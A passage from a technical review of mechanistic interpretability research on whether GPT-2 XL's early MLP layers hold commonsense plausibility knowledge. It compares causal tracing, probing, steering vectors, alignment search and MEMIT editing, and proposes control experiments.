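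The answer format could also move the peak. To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model needs one specific property of the subject. To reject "A marker fuses a house", it may need only the coarser information that a marker is a small object, which could be available several layers earlier. One control is to train GPT-2 XL to label encyclopedic statements as True or False and trace those. If "The Space Needle is in Seattle" then peaked near layer 5, the format or the training would explain the depth, rather than common sense.

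### Common sense, a new classifier, or word meaning?

The largest uncertainty comes from base-finetuning. This training gave GPT-2 XL about 770 weight updates on PEP3k and about 310 on 20Q, and the early site appeared only afterward.

Gupta and colleagues favor the interpretation that the site reflects common sense GPT-2 learned in pretraining. On this view, the model had already learned, for example, what people can swallow, and the labelled examples taught it to use that knowledge to judge plausibility. A few hundred updates at a low learning rate seem too few to teach a model much about the physical world, which supports this explanation.

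The training examples may be enough to teach the model to classify by which words tend to appear with each label, a shortcut that PEP3k's small vocabulary makes easy. Early MLP layers would be a reasonable place to store such associations between individual words and labels.

It is also possible that the early layers work out what each word means, as they would for any task, and that the judgment takes place elsewhere. Any noise that hides the meaning of "paintball" will damage the verdict, and a clean representation of the word will repair it. Several studies of how models read words make this a serious possibility:

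- *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) sets out the hypothesis that transformer language models work in four stages. In the first, early layers combine local context to turn raw tokens into representations of words and entities, a process called detokenization.
- *From Tokens to Words* (2024) presents evidence that models retrieve word representations from MLP layers before these appear in the hidden state of the word's last token.
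- In *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), experiments on twelve models placed detokenization mostly in the first 6% to 30% of layers.

In a 48-layer model, 6% to 30% is roughly layers 3 to 14, which includes GPT-2 XL's peaks at layers 5 and 12. The type of layer and the position within the word also match. Detokenization research mainly concerns words that the tokenizer has split, so it applies less directly to a word like "man". But even for whole words, the lowest MLP layer in GPT-2 has a large influence regardless of the task. Zhang and Nanda note this when they set aside the high effects in the first three layers of their own traces.

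The effect at the subject supports the same conclusion. GPT-2's state at "man" can't depend on "swallows" or "paintball", which come later, so it can't contain a judgment about the event. At most, it holds information about men that a later step uses.

The word-meaning explanation could still hold even though the pretrained model also processes words and its map shows no early site. That model's answers were close to chance, so they hardly depended on what the words meant, and tracing could not detect this processing. Base-finetuning made the answers depend on the words, which alone could make an existing process visible to tracing.

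Two experiments would do much to separate the explanations. In the first, the experimenter freezes the lower third of the network at its pretrained weights during base-finetuning. If the model still reaches about 77% and the early site stays where it was, then what those layers contribute came from pretraining. If accuracy collapses or the site moves to higher layers, the original site probably depended on something the model learned from the labelled examples.

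The other experiment would use the same sentences but train a second copy of GPT-2 XL to answer True or False to a question that requires word meaning but no judgment of plausibility, such as whether the object is a living thing. Noise on the object of "A man swallows a paintball" would then damage both models' answers. If both models had an early site of the same depth and shape, that would suggest the site is involved in reading the word. If the site appeared only for plausibility, or was much stronger there, that would be evidence that the early layers hold something specific to common sense. Gupta and colleagues ran neither control.

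Using a pretrained model that can judge plausibility well from a prompt alone would avoid the training problem, but it would still require the second control. Gupta and colleagues name larger models as the natural next step and say they lacked the resources to test them. GPT-2 Large and XL belong to the same model family, and both learned the same True-or-False format from the same short statements. Their agreement makes it less likely that the result came from an error in a single run, but it is little evidence about other families, some of which rely more on early attention when recalling facts.

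Gupta and colleagues concluded in the first draft of their study that commonsense knowledge itself is strongly localized in the early layers. Their published conclusion instead describes strong causal relations between plausibility judgments and early MLP layers. The traces support the published wording for the base-finetuned GPT-2 models. For now, the simplest explanation for the early-layer effect is that those layers process word meanings. The traces do not show where the model computes whether the described event could happen.

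## Does the causal effect peak at the subject, the verb or the object?

Gupta and colleagues found an early causal effect at whichever word of a plausibility statement they damaged, whether subject, verb or object, and it was strongest at that word's last token. The object's effect was the largest and peaked latest, but the experiment's design makes it hard to conclude that the object matters most.

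### Peak layers and heights

With noise on each word in turn, the average indirect effect (AIE) on PEP3k was highest at these layers:

| Damaged word | GPT-2 Large (36 layers) | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 8 | 5 |
| Verb | 4 | 5 |
| Object | 12 | 12 |

The object peaks last in both models. In Large the subject peaks four layers after the verb, while in XL they peak together. Gupta and colleagues also identified the five neighbouring layers with the highest average effect for each word. In XL these were layers 2 to 6 for the subject, 3 to 7 for the verb and 9 to 13 for the object, so the object's band is separate from the other two. In Large the subject's band (8 to 12) overlaps the object's (10 to 14), so only XL shows an early subject and verb followed by a late object.

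The heights of the peaks in XL, in percentage points, rise from left to right through the sentence:

| Damaged word | Hidden state restored | MLP outputs restored | Attention outputs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 7.8 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| Verb | 14.6 | 14.8 | 3.3 |
| Object | 18.6 | 18.4 | 5.6 |

Damaging the object also produced a small peak in the lowest layers, before the main one. If phrase length is the cause, single-token objects would produce the small peak and longer objects the main one. Grouping the objects by length would test this, but Gupta and colleagues report only the average.

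### What three separate runs can compare

Suppose noise is added to "paintball" in "A man swallows a paintball:". The states at "man" and "swallows" come before the corrupted word, so they are identical in the clean and corrupted runs at every layer. Replacing the corrupted states with the clean ones therefore changes nothing, and the indirect effect at the subject and verb is exactly zero, however heavily the model relies on those words.

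If the noise falls on "man" instead, the embeddings of "swallows" and "paintball" are still clean, so restoring them at the bottom does nothing either. Their states go wrong only after attention has carried the damage over from "man". The possibilities for each run are:

| Noise on | Effect possible at "man" | Effect possible at "swallows" | Effect possible at "paintball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | from the bottom layer | once damage has spread | once damage has spread |
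| "swallows" | never | from the bottom layer | once damage has spread |
| "paintball" | never | never | from the bottom layer |

In the lowest layers, then, an effect can appear only at the damaged word. That part of the finding follows from the method and would hold for any task in which the word affects the answer. An effect at some other word would be more informative. For example, if damaging "man" produced a strong middle-layer effect at "paintball", it would suggest that the model combines the subject and object there. Gupta and colleagues discuss the damaged word and the end of the prompt, but not the words in between.

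The heights are hard to compare as well, because each run has its own total effect, the probability that the noise removes. In this invented example, the indirect effects are close to the measured averages for the subject and object:

| | Subject damaged | Object damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True", clean | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| With noise | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| With the best state restored | 0.90 | 0.69 |
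| Indirect effect | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Total effect | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Share recovered | 80% | 45% |

In this example, the indirect effect at the object's site is more than twice that at the subject's. However, restoring the subject's site recovers most of what the noise removed, while restoring the object's site recovers less than half. The total effects measure how much the verdict depends on each word. Here it depends mostly on the object, although a single state accounts for a larger share of the subject's effect. The published results don't include total effects for each word, so they can't show whether GPT-2 XL resembles this example.

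### Why might the object peak later?

One explanation is that the object comes last of the three words, so it is the first position where the model can represent the whole event. The lower layers at "paintball" might encode what a paintball is, and the layers around 12 might combine this with the man and the swallowing. Restoring a clean state at layer 12 would then recover the result of both steps, while restoring one at layer 5 would recover only the first.

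The subject's information may also move to later words earlier, through attention in the lower layers, and be passed on from there. By layer 12, the states of those words may already contain the damaged version, so repairing "man" comes too late. Little follows the object except the colon, so its state could stay useful until the final token reads it, which may happen in higher layers. This would produce a late peak at the object even if no judgment happens there.

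The attention results give no particular support to the idea that the model combines the three words at the object, though they are only a weak check. Combining the words at "paintball" requires attention to bring in the other two, so one might expect attention to matter more there. The attention effect is largest at the object, at 5.6 points, but so is the MLP effect. Attention's peak is 30% as high as the MLP peak for the object, compared with 34% for the subject and 22% for the verb.

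### Tracing the relation in encyclopedic facts

The closest comparison for the verb is the relation in an encyclopedic fact, such as "is in the city of". In *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2023) added noise to the relation words of 1,207 factual statements and traced GPT-2 XL. Like Gupta and colleagues, they found an early effect at the damaged words, but they also found a strong attention effect in the middle layers at the last damaged token. In severed tracing, the MLP layers mattered in the early and middle parts of the network, and attention in layers 10 to 20.

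*Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, goes further and links relational knowledge to higher MLP layers and middle-to-upper attention layers. The 2023 traces support the attention claim much better than the MLP claim. In those traces, the effect of restoring states in the higher layers seemed not to depend on the MLP layers there at all.

The verb result agrees with this work on the early effect, which is partly automatic. The two differ on attention, which had little effect at the verb compared with the MLP layers.

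The disagreement may come from the positions of the words in the prompt. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the relation runs to the end of the prompt, so when the relation is damaged, the last damaged token is also the token from which the model predicts its answer. Attention has to bring the subject's properties to that token whichever words the experimenter damages. In a plausibility statement, the object and a colon follow the verb, so the model does not predict its answer from the verb's last token.

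Liu, Liu and colleagues provide evidence for this explanation in *Relation Also Knows*. They damaged the relation in 1,000 facts, again in GPT-2 XL. Some of their prompts put relation words on both sides of the subject, as in "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is". Nearly all the meaning of that relation comes before the name, but restoring the words there recovered very little. The effect was concentrated at the last relation token, here "is", where the MLP layers were active from the early layers to the middle-late ones. Since "is" seems unlikely to have much to do with mother tongues, the model probably gathers the relevant information at that token because the answer comes next.

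In their summary of research on factual recall in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) describe a similar process, in which attention carries information about the relation to the position just before the answer and several mechanisms add their contributions together. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish five relation types using the outputs of attention heads at that position. With Llama-3.2-1B, the classifier was right 90% of the time when it could use what the heads had gathered from every word, but only 65% when limited to what came from the last token of the first entity (guessing would give 20%). Much of the information about the relation must therefore come from other words.

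Relation-side traces also differ on depth. The trace in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* led to the fifth MLP layer, close to the verb's peaks at layers 4 and 5. Liu and colleagues' trace points to a much longer range of layers, and Wei and colleagues' trace also points to attention in layers 10 to 20. The verb result therefore fits some of this work, but there is no settled relation-side result for it to confirm.

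Wei and colleagues (2023) also argue that models represent entities and relations separately, because edits to one do not carry over to the other. They used ROME, a single-fact editor, to change how GPT-2 XL completes prompts such as "The relation between Lyon and Beirut is". They counted an edit as a success if the new answer became more probable than the old one. By that measure, 99.99% of relation edits succeeded when the prompt asked for the relation, but only 27.92% did when it asked for the object. Object edits appeared to transfer better, with 96.12% success when the prompt asked for the relation. But after these edits, the average margin between the new and old answers was 97.94 points for the object and only 0.17 for the relation. So neither kind of edit had much effect on the other answer. This could mean that the model stores entities and relations separately, or only that an edit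 made with one wording of a question does not affect answers to a very different wording.

### How the type of damage changes the map

Zhang and Nanda tested how the choice of damaged word affects the results, using a task whose mechanism in GPT-2 Small researchers had already worked out. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Three attention heads, called Name Movers, copy the right name to the output, and four others, called S-Inhibition heads, largely determine what the Name Movers do.

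When Zhang and Nanda damaged the second "John", they missed at least two of the three Name Movers but found two or three of the S-Inhibition heads. When they damaged the first "John" and "Mary" instead, five of their six combinations of method and measure found all three Name Movers, but none of the six found an S-Inhibition head. Both sets of heads belong to the known mechanism. Each trace followed the information that its damage removed and missed other parts of the same computation.

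Adding noise to "man", "swallows" and "paintball" could likewise reveal different parts of one judgment. The peaks at layers 5, 5 and 12 would then each locate one part of the judgment, and none would be its single true location. Zhang and Nanda recommend damaging different words where a task allows it, as Gupta and colleagues did.

They also show how noise can distort the result for a given word. In clean runs on the "Mary" task, the Name Movers' attention to "Mary" averaged 0.58. Noise on the second "John" split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and the first "John" (0.21). Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" kept the mechanism working but changed its output to the other name. When Zhang and Nanda then restored the S-Inhibition heads, the score was 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise, where 1 means full recovery. The same heads appeared about half as important after noise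 because it had disrupted something else that their effect depends on.

Scaling the noise results up or down can't correct for this. Noise gave the higher peaks for factual recall, but swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp for addition and subtraction in GPT-J. For plausibility, the distortion might also differ between the subject, verb and object, which would change their ranking.

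The choice of measure can also alter the comparison between words. In the invented example above, the indirect effects were 0.08 for the subject and 0.19 for the object. In logit difference, the measure that Zhang and Nanda prefer, the gains are 0.68 and 0.80. The ratio falls from more than two to about 1.2 because the same change in logit difference changes probability more when the probability is near 0.50. A word therefore tends to have a higher peak in probability if damaging it leaves the model undecided than if damaging it leaves the model fairly confident.

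Another of their objections to probability as a measure applies less here. If noise cuts the right answer's probability to 0.03, restoring a state can lower it by at most 0.03, so components that work against the right answer are hard to detect. With two labels and a noisy probability near 0.50, restoring such a component can lower the probability much further, which makes it easier to detect.

### A test with minimal pairs

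A fairer comparison would start from one plausible statement and make it implausible in three ways, changing a single word each time:

| Changed word | Statement | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| None | A man swallows a paintball | True |
| Subject | A marker swallows a paintball | False |
| Verb | A man hatches a paintball | False |
| Object | A man swallows a desk | False |

PEP3k already contains some suitable material, such as the bear that can hug a man and the horse that can't.

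Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, show that this kind of design also works on computer code. They wrote 45 sets of short Python programs in which a small change, such as "even" to "odd" in a description, makes the description and the code disagree. Every version had the same number of tokens. They copied internal states between versions, in both directions, in four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Early layers were sensitive at the changed words, middle layers at a few tokens in between, and later layers at the end of the prompt. The early effect at the changed words is further evidence that this part of the pattern is not specific to common sense.

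For plausibility, copying states in both directions between "A man swallows a paintball" and "A man swallows a desk" would show which states can switch the model's verdict from implausible to plausible and which can switch it the other way. Dividing each change in logit difference by the total difference between the two statements would put the effects of the subject, verb and object on the same scale, and publishing those totals would show how much the verdict depends on each word. It would also be better to restore single layers before windows of layers, because Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several MLP layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects.

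Swapping a word also traces narrower information than adding noise does. Noise hides everything about "paintball", including that it is a solid object. Replacing "paintball" with "desk" keeps the properties they share and mainly changes size and shape, which determine whether a man can swallow the object.

The object's position would be the most useful part of the map when only the subject has changed. "Paintball" is then the same word in both statements, so any effect there must come from information about the man or the marker that has reached its state. A strong effect at "paintball" in the middle layers would favour the idea that the model assembles the event at the object. If the effect went straight from the subject to the end of the prompt, the late object peak would more likely reflect when information leaves each word.

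Changing the word order would help separate the object's role from its position. In "A paintball is what a man swallows", the object comes first. If the late peak stayed at "paintball", it would be related to the word being the object. If it moved to "swallows", it would come from the word being last. For a fair comparison, GPT-2 would need base-finetuning on both word orders.

The main practical limit is the model's accuracy, because the comparison requires statements that the model classifies correctly in all four versions. If GPT-2 XL is right 77% of the time and its errors are independent, only about 35% of the sets would qualify, so the experimenter would need either a large collection of statements or a more accurate model.

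## Do other methods find plausibility and property knowledge in the same layers?

Other methods mostly do not find this knowledge in the same layers as causal tracing. Methods that look for a judgment of a whole event's plausibility find it from the middle layers up, usually at the end of the sentence, whereas causal tracing of GPT-2 XL peaked at layers 5 and 12 of 48. But the two results concern different words. Classifiers that look for the properties of a single noun find them in early layers, at about the depth of the tracing peaks.

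### What pretrained models know about impossible events

Most of this work uses models that never trained on plausibility labels, so it avoids the doubt that base-finetuning raises about the traces. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, which appeared in a journal in 2023, compared the probabilities that five such models give to paired sentences with the same words in a different order. In 128 pairs, the worse sentence is mostly impossible, such as "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129, such as "The boy tutored the nanny", it is usually only unlikely. A model scores a point when it gives the better sentence the higher probability:

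| | Possible vs impossible | Likely vs unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 100% | 95% |
| MPT (30 billion parameters) | 97% | 84% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-2 XL | 95% | 74% |

The human score is perfect partly because the researchers dropped participants who didn't rate the possible sentences clearly above the impossible ones. Still, the gap between the columns is much wider for the models than for people.

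GPT-2 XL's 95% is far above the 51% it scored when Gupta and colleagues asked it "True or False?" about PEP3k statements. Some of the gap must come from the sentences themselves. Most of the impossible sentences break a simple rule about the verb, such as that only a living thing can buy something. Linguists call these rules selectional restrictions, and a model can learn them from which nouns appear with which verbs. "A man swallows a desk" breaks no rule about living things. To see that it is implausible, a model has to know roughly how big a desk is. Kauf and colleagues list such physical constraints as still to be tested.

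Even the knowledge of selectional restrictions is easy to upset. Michaelov and colleagues, whose sentences about the discovery of a cure vary possibility and word association separately, also tested ten Pythia models, a family that differs mainly in size. These are the results for the largest, with 12 billion parameters, at the end of its training:

| Possible word | Impossible word | Possible word preferred |
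|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 100% |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 92% |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 74% |
| guest (atypical, unrelated) | medication (related) | 29% |

The last figure is well below the 50% expected from guessing, and it does not improve with model size. It stays between 25% and 38% across the ten models, the smallest of which has 14 million parameters. Models also scored below chance on Mandarin pairs of the same kind.

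The models might lack an internal representation of the fact that medication can't discover anything, or they might have one and still predict the associated word. Output probabilities can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have examined the hidden states.

### Reading plausibility with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. The experimenter runs the model on labelled sentences, stores the state *h* at one token and layer, and fits a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

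$$P(\text{plausible}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

matches the labels as well as possible. The test uses sentences that the probe did not see in training. Repeating this at every layer shows where the information is available in a simple form. It does not show that the model uses the information, so probe results are correlational.

Kauf and colleagues put an end-of-text marker after each sentence and probed GPT-2 XL's state there, since a state at that position can depend on every word. They always kept both versions of a sentence together in either the training or the test set. For a ceiling, they trained the same kind of classifier on people's average ratings. They reported how far the probes fell short of that ceiling in each third of the network, which gives these accuracies for GPT-2 XL on active sentences:

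| Probe | Lowest third | Middle third | Top third | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 65% | 81% | 83% | 92% |
| Impossible events only | 82% | near ceiling | near ceiling | 98% |
| Unlikely events only | 56% | 72% | 74% | 84% |
| Trained on impossible, tested on unlikely | 52% | 62% | 62% | 73% |

So plausibility is readable from the middle layers to the top. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so its lowest third ends at layer 16. All three tracing peaks lie in that third, where this probe does worst and is little better than chance on unlikely events.

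The last row suggests that much of the signal for impossible events is specific to them. A probe trained to detect inanimate buyers helps little with sentences about nannies and boys. Probes trained only on active sentences also performed close to chance on passive ones in GPT-2 XL's middle and top layers, though probes trained on both forms reached about 76% to 78%. A model could therefore contain several narrow signals of plausibility without a general one.

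Where a probe seems to find information also depends on how the experimenter extracts the hidden state. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed ten models for 58 properties of words, such as concreteness and emotional tone. When they fed in each word alone, accuracy varied more between layers and peaked later. When they took the word from real sentences, accuracy stayed at 80% to 90% of its best value through much of the network. When accuracy varies so little between layers, the single best layer means little. The rise from the lowest third of layers to the middle third in GPT-2 XL is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't justify the claim that plausibility is at layer 23.

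### Directions that separate the improbable from the impossible

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for more general signs of plausibility. They used four categories, which they call modal categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Probable | chilling a drink using ice |
| Improbable | chilling a drink using snow |
| Impossible | chilling a drink using fire |
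| Inconceivable | chilling a drink using yesterday |

Their sentences come from *Shades of Zero* (2025). People in that study gave impossible and inconceivable events about the same near-zero likelihood but could still tell them apart, so the difference between fire and "yesterday" is not just one of likelihood.

For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues computed a modal difference vector. They ran the model on two sentences that differ in category, took the hidden state at the final full stop of each, and subtracted one from the other. Averaging over *n* such pairs gives

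$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-})\right)$$

where *x*⁺ is, say, the probable sentence and *x*⁻ the impossible one. To classify a new pair, they took the dot product of each sentence's state with the vector and compared the results. In an invented example with states of only two numbers, one pair gives a difference of (2, −1) and another gives (4, 1), so the average is (3, 0). If a new sentence about swallowing a candy has the state (2, 5) and one about swallowing a desk has (1, 7), their scores are 6 and 3, and the candy sentence counts as the more probable. Unlike a probe, the method fits no weights by trial and error, which leaves it less room to learn accidental patterns.

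They chose the layer for each vector on the original sentences and then tested the vectors on three other datasets. In models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors classified pairs at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. The vectors also stayed accurate on the role-swapped sentences from Kauf and colleagues and on sentences with misleading word associations like those Michaelov and colleagues used, where sentence probability was systematically wrong. In these larger models, at least, the hidden states distinguish the possible from the impossible even where the predictions don't, which answers the question that output probabilities left open.

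The vectors also track degrees of plausibility. With Gemma-2-9B, the researchers fitted a small model that uses an event's scores on three of the vectors to predict what percentage of people will call it possible. For staying awake for five hours, five days and five years, the predictions were 94%, 67% and 25%, while the actual percentages were 100%, 53% and 5%. Predictions based on sentence probability hardly changed, at 59%, 63% and 60%.

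As the layers got deeper, the vectors first separated inconceivable sentences from all the others, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Separating swallowing a paintball from swallowing a desk, as PEP3k's labels do, requires the last of these distinctions. If the order holds for such events, their plausibility should become detectable in later layers than that of "The laptop bought the teacher".

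GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, falls below the two-billion threshold. Results for the models below it were mixed, and sentence probability distinguished probable from inconceivable sentences better than the vectors did. Lepori and colleagues infer that these models have no single direction for both inanimate agents and misplaced abstract nouns. This is consistent with the results of the GPT-2 XL probes, which did well on the kind of sentence they were trained on and poorly on others. The threshold may partly reflect which models were tested, since four of the six below it are GPT-2 models, which are older than the rest. The researchers measured the order of layers only in models above the threshold, so it is indirect evidence about the model that Gupta and colleagues traced.

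Even if a direction classifies sentences, the model may not use it. To test this, Lepori and colleagues added the vectors, multiplied by five, to the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B while the models completed 30 sentence openings. After "Someone measured the furniture using a", Gemma normally continued with "tape measure". When pushed toward the impossible, its continuations included "telescope" and "microscope". The effect was not reliable for every opening, and Llama still wrote about hitting a ball with a bat when pushed toward the inconceivable. On average, though, the unmodified model assigned lower probability to the text as the push went from improbable to impossible to inconceivable.

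This is causal evidence, but the researchers rightly call it preliminary. They compared steered text only with unsteered text, and strong steering in almost any direction will make a model's writing less likely. Steering with equal strength in a random direction would have been a useful control. The test also covers only what the models write, so it doesn't show whether the same vectors affect how they judge sentences written by others.

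### Swapping a judgment about categories

Distributed alignment search goes further than a probe because it changes the model's answer. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) used it in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* to study property inheritance, the inference that if birds have some property, robins have it too. They asked four instruction-tuned models questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Because "daxable" is an invented word, a model can't have memorized the answer and has to rely on how the two nouns are related.

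The method requires two questions with different answers. Suppose the base question is "If birds are daxable, are sofas daxable?" (No), and the source question is "If tools are daxable, are hammers daxable?" (Yes). The experimenter runs the model on both, then copies part of the hidden state from the source run into the base run at the same layer and position. If that part represents "the second thing is a kind of the first", the model should now answer Yes to the base question.

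A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and the relevant information may be spread across many of them. The method therefore learns a new set of axes on which the information is concentrated, and swaps only the values along those axes. In its simplest form, with the chosen axes as the rows of a matrix *W*, the new state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + W^{\top}W\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

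Training adjusts *W*, but not the model, to make as many swaps as possible produce the expected answer. The score is the share of new swaps that do.

Swaps worked poorly at the first noun, before the model has read the second. They worked well at the last token of the second noun and at the end of the prompt:

| Model | Layers | Best layer, second noun | Best layer, end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
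| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 10 | 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 10 | 15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 10 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 15 | 35 |

The best swaps succeeded 80% to 90% of the time, close to the share of questions that the models originally answered correctly. A method with so much freedom might be able to train almost any state to produce almost any answer. But success was always lower when Rodriguez and colleagues replaced Yes and No with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view", so the results depended at least partly on the task.

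It did not pick up category membership alone. Rodriguez and colleagues tested the swaps on members that are unlike their category and on non-members that resemble it. For example, a bee is more similar to the average bird than a penguin is, by a measure based on people's judgments of which object is the odd one out. On these hard cases, success fell from 80–85% to 63–67%. When similarity was measured by how words are used in text, success fell by only three to five points. The researchers conclude that category and similarity are entangled in the models' states. The models may instead answer the hard cases by similarity more often, but that would also mean that they don't keep the two separate.

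*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl, 2026) uses a stricter test. It replaces parts of the model's state at one subject, such as "Amsterdam", with those from another, such as "Australia". The model should then call Amsterdam a country instead of a city, but still place it in the Netherlands. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the best single-layer setup, at layer 17, changed the category in 53% of cases and preserved the other facts in 66%. Swapping in layers 22 to 25 together raised these figures to 59% and 74%. Swaps in the lowest layers rarely changed the category. Even the best setup often damaged other facts, so the swaps can control category knowledge but don't cleanly separate it from other knowledge.

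Ordinary next-word prediction is enough to produce such categories. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) mixed facts about eight made-up entities into the training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. The facts never named the categories, so the models could infer them only from the properties that entities shared. After training, the models extended a new property more readily to entities in the same category than to entities in other categories. Grouping the entities' states by similarity at layer 8 of 16 in the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 recovered the full category tree. This evidence is correlational and comes from a layer chosen in advance, so it shows that the structure exists but not that it is specific to that layer. The result does make it easier to believe that GPT-2 XL had learned something about men and paintballs before base-finetuning.

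### Why tracing peaks earlier

The most useful link between the two sets of results comes from probing words instead of sentences. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B short phrases such as "An apple" and probed the state at the noun for 20 properties, including whether the thing is edible. The properties were most readable in layers 2 to 7 of 28. Relations between two things, such as how likely a tractor is to be on a farm or whether a deer would eat a leaf, were most readable in layers 8 to 12.

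Scaled to GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, those ranges become roughly 3 to 12 for properties of one thing and 14 to 21 for relations between two. All three of GPT-2 XL's tracing peaks fall within the first range, but the peak for the object is at the upper edge, and relative depth is only a rough guide. In a Llama model with 80 layers, relations were most readable in layers 12 to 16 and 25 to 33. As a fraction of total depth, the lower of these ranges is shallower than GPT-2 XL's peak for the object, so the comparison doesn't rule out some combining of words at that peak.

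Causal tracing and probing also measure different things. Tracing at a content word such as "paintball" shows where the model needs that word's information, because the restored state only has to contain what later layers need to produce a judgment. A probe at the end of the sentence shows where a combined judgment is available, because it succeeds only if the model has already computed that judgment and moved the result to that position.

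The swaps at "Amsterdam" peak later than the traces for a similar reason. Replacing the whole state near the bottom of the network would make the model treat Amsterdam as Australia, changing the category along with everything else. In the stricter test, a swap must change the category and leave the rest unchanged, which is possible only once the model represents the category somewhat separately.

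The choice of which word to probe affects the results as much as the choice of method. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the phrases and probed the last word, the same properties and relations were still readable, but in deeper layers. The late site in the traces matches where the sentence probes find a verdict, though any task would produce that site.

| Method | Where it intervenes or reads | Layers | Evidence |
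|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing, GPT-2 XL | the damaged word | 5, 5 and 12 of 48 | causal |
| Probe for noun properties (Bogdan) | the noun | 2–7 of 28 | correlational |
| Probe for relations (Bogdan) | the second noun | 8–12 of 28 | correlational |
| Probe for plausibility (Kauf and colleagues), GPT-2 XL | end of sentence | middle third and above | correlational |
| Modal difference vectors (Lepori and colleagues) | final full stop | broad distinctions before fine ones | correlational, with a preliminary causal test |
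| Swaps for inheritance (Rodriguez and colleagues) | second noun | 10 of 26 or 32, 15 of 42 | causal |
| Swaps for category (Zhang and colleagues) | the subject | 17 or 22–25 of 36 | causal |

Outside tracing, the causal results concern categories or generated text, and the direct evidence on where plausibility verdicts become available is correlational. Distributed alignment search could test this causally by swapping verdicts between unrelated events. The swap could be trained in the base-finetuned GPT-2 XL on many pairs such as the source "A dog closes a door" (True) and the base "A fish throws an elephant" (False). These events share no content words, so copying information about doors should not make the model label the elephant event True. If swaps at the object succeeded around layer 12, the verdict would already be available there. If they succeeded only at the end of the prompt and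 in higher layers, the early site would more likely be supplying word meanings to a judgment made elsewhere.

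## How does MEMIT edit a plausibility judgment, and does it correct mistakes?

Changing the weights of the early layers can change a plausibility judgment, whether those layers supply common sense or only word meanings. By using MEMIT to edit three early MLP layers, Gupta and colleagues corrected 88% of the mistakes that base-finetuned GPT-2 XL made on PEP3k's Edit Set, but the edits also made 7% of its right answers wrong. Further training did much worse. But whoever makes the edits has to know in advance which statements the model gets wrong, so the result shows that chosen judgments can be installed and gives little evidence about whether the edited model judges new events any better.

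Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed MEMIT to insert thousands of encyclopedic facts at once. After they wrote 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the true one 98.9% of the time. They also used MEMIT to correct real mistakes, raising the share of 289 stars that GPT-J placed in the right constellation from 53% to 86%. They did not claim that the method covers spatial reasoning, which one might need to see that a man can't swallow a desk.

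### One statement from False to True

"Soil absorbs oil" is labeled True in PEP3k, but both base-finetuned GPT-2 models classified it as False. Editing the verb in layers 6 to 8 works best for PEP3k in GPT-2 XL, so this example follows the state at "absorbs". The probabilities in the example are invented.

MEMIT starts by looking for a hidden state that would produce the right answer, and leaves the weights alone while it does so. Let *h* be the state at "absorbs" after layer 8, the last layer to be edited, and suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.20. Gradient descent, a search that repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that reduces an error, finds a vector δ to add to *h*. With *h* + δ in place, the layers above might give "True" a probability of 0.97. The new state is

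$$z = h + \arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{h+\delta}(\text{True} \mid x_j,\ \text{statement})$$

where the *x* are *N* random scraps of text placed before the statement, so that the new state works in more than one context. In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues took 25 steps and kept δ shorter than three quarters of the length of *h*.

MEMIT must next make the network produce *z* by itself. The second weight matrix of an MLP layer, *W*, can be viewed as mapping keys to values. Here the key *k* is the activation at "absorbs", and the target value *m* is the current output, *Wk*, plus a correction that moves the state towards *z*.

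Changing *W* for this key also changes its output for other keys. ROME, the single-fact editor, forces its one new pair to hold exactly. MEMIT has many new pairs to fit, so it looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over old and new pairs together:

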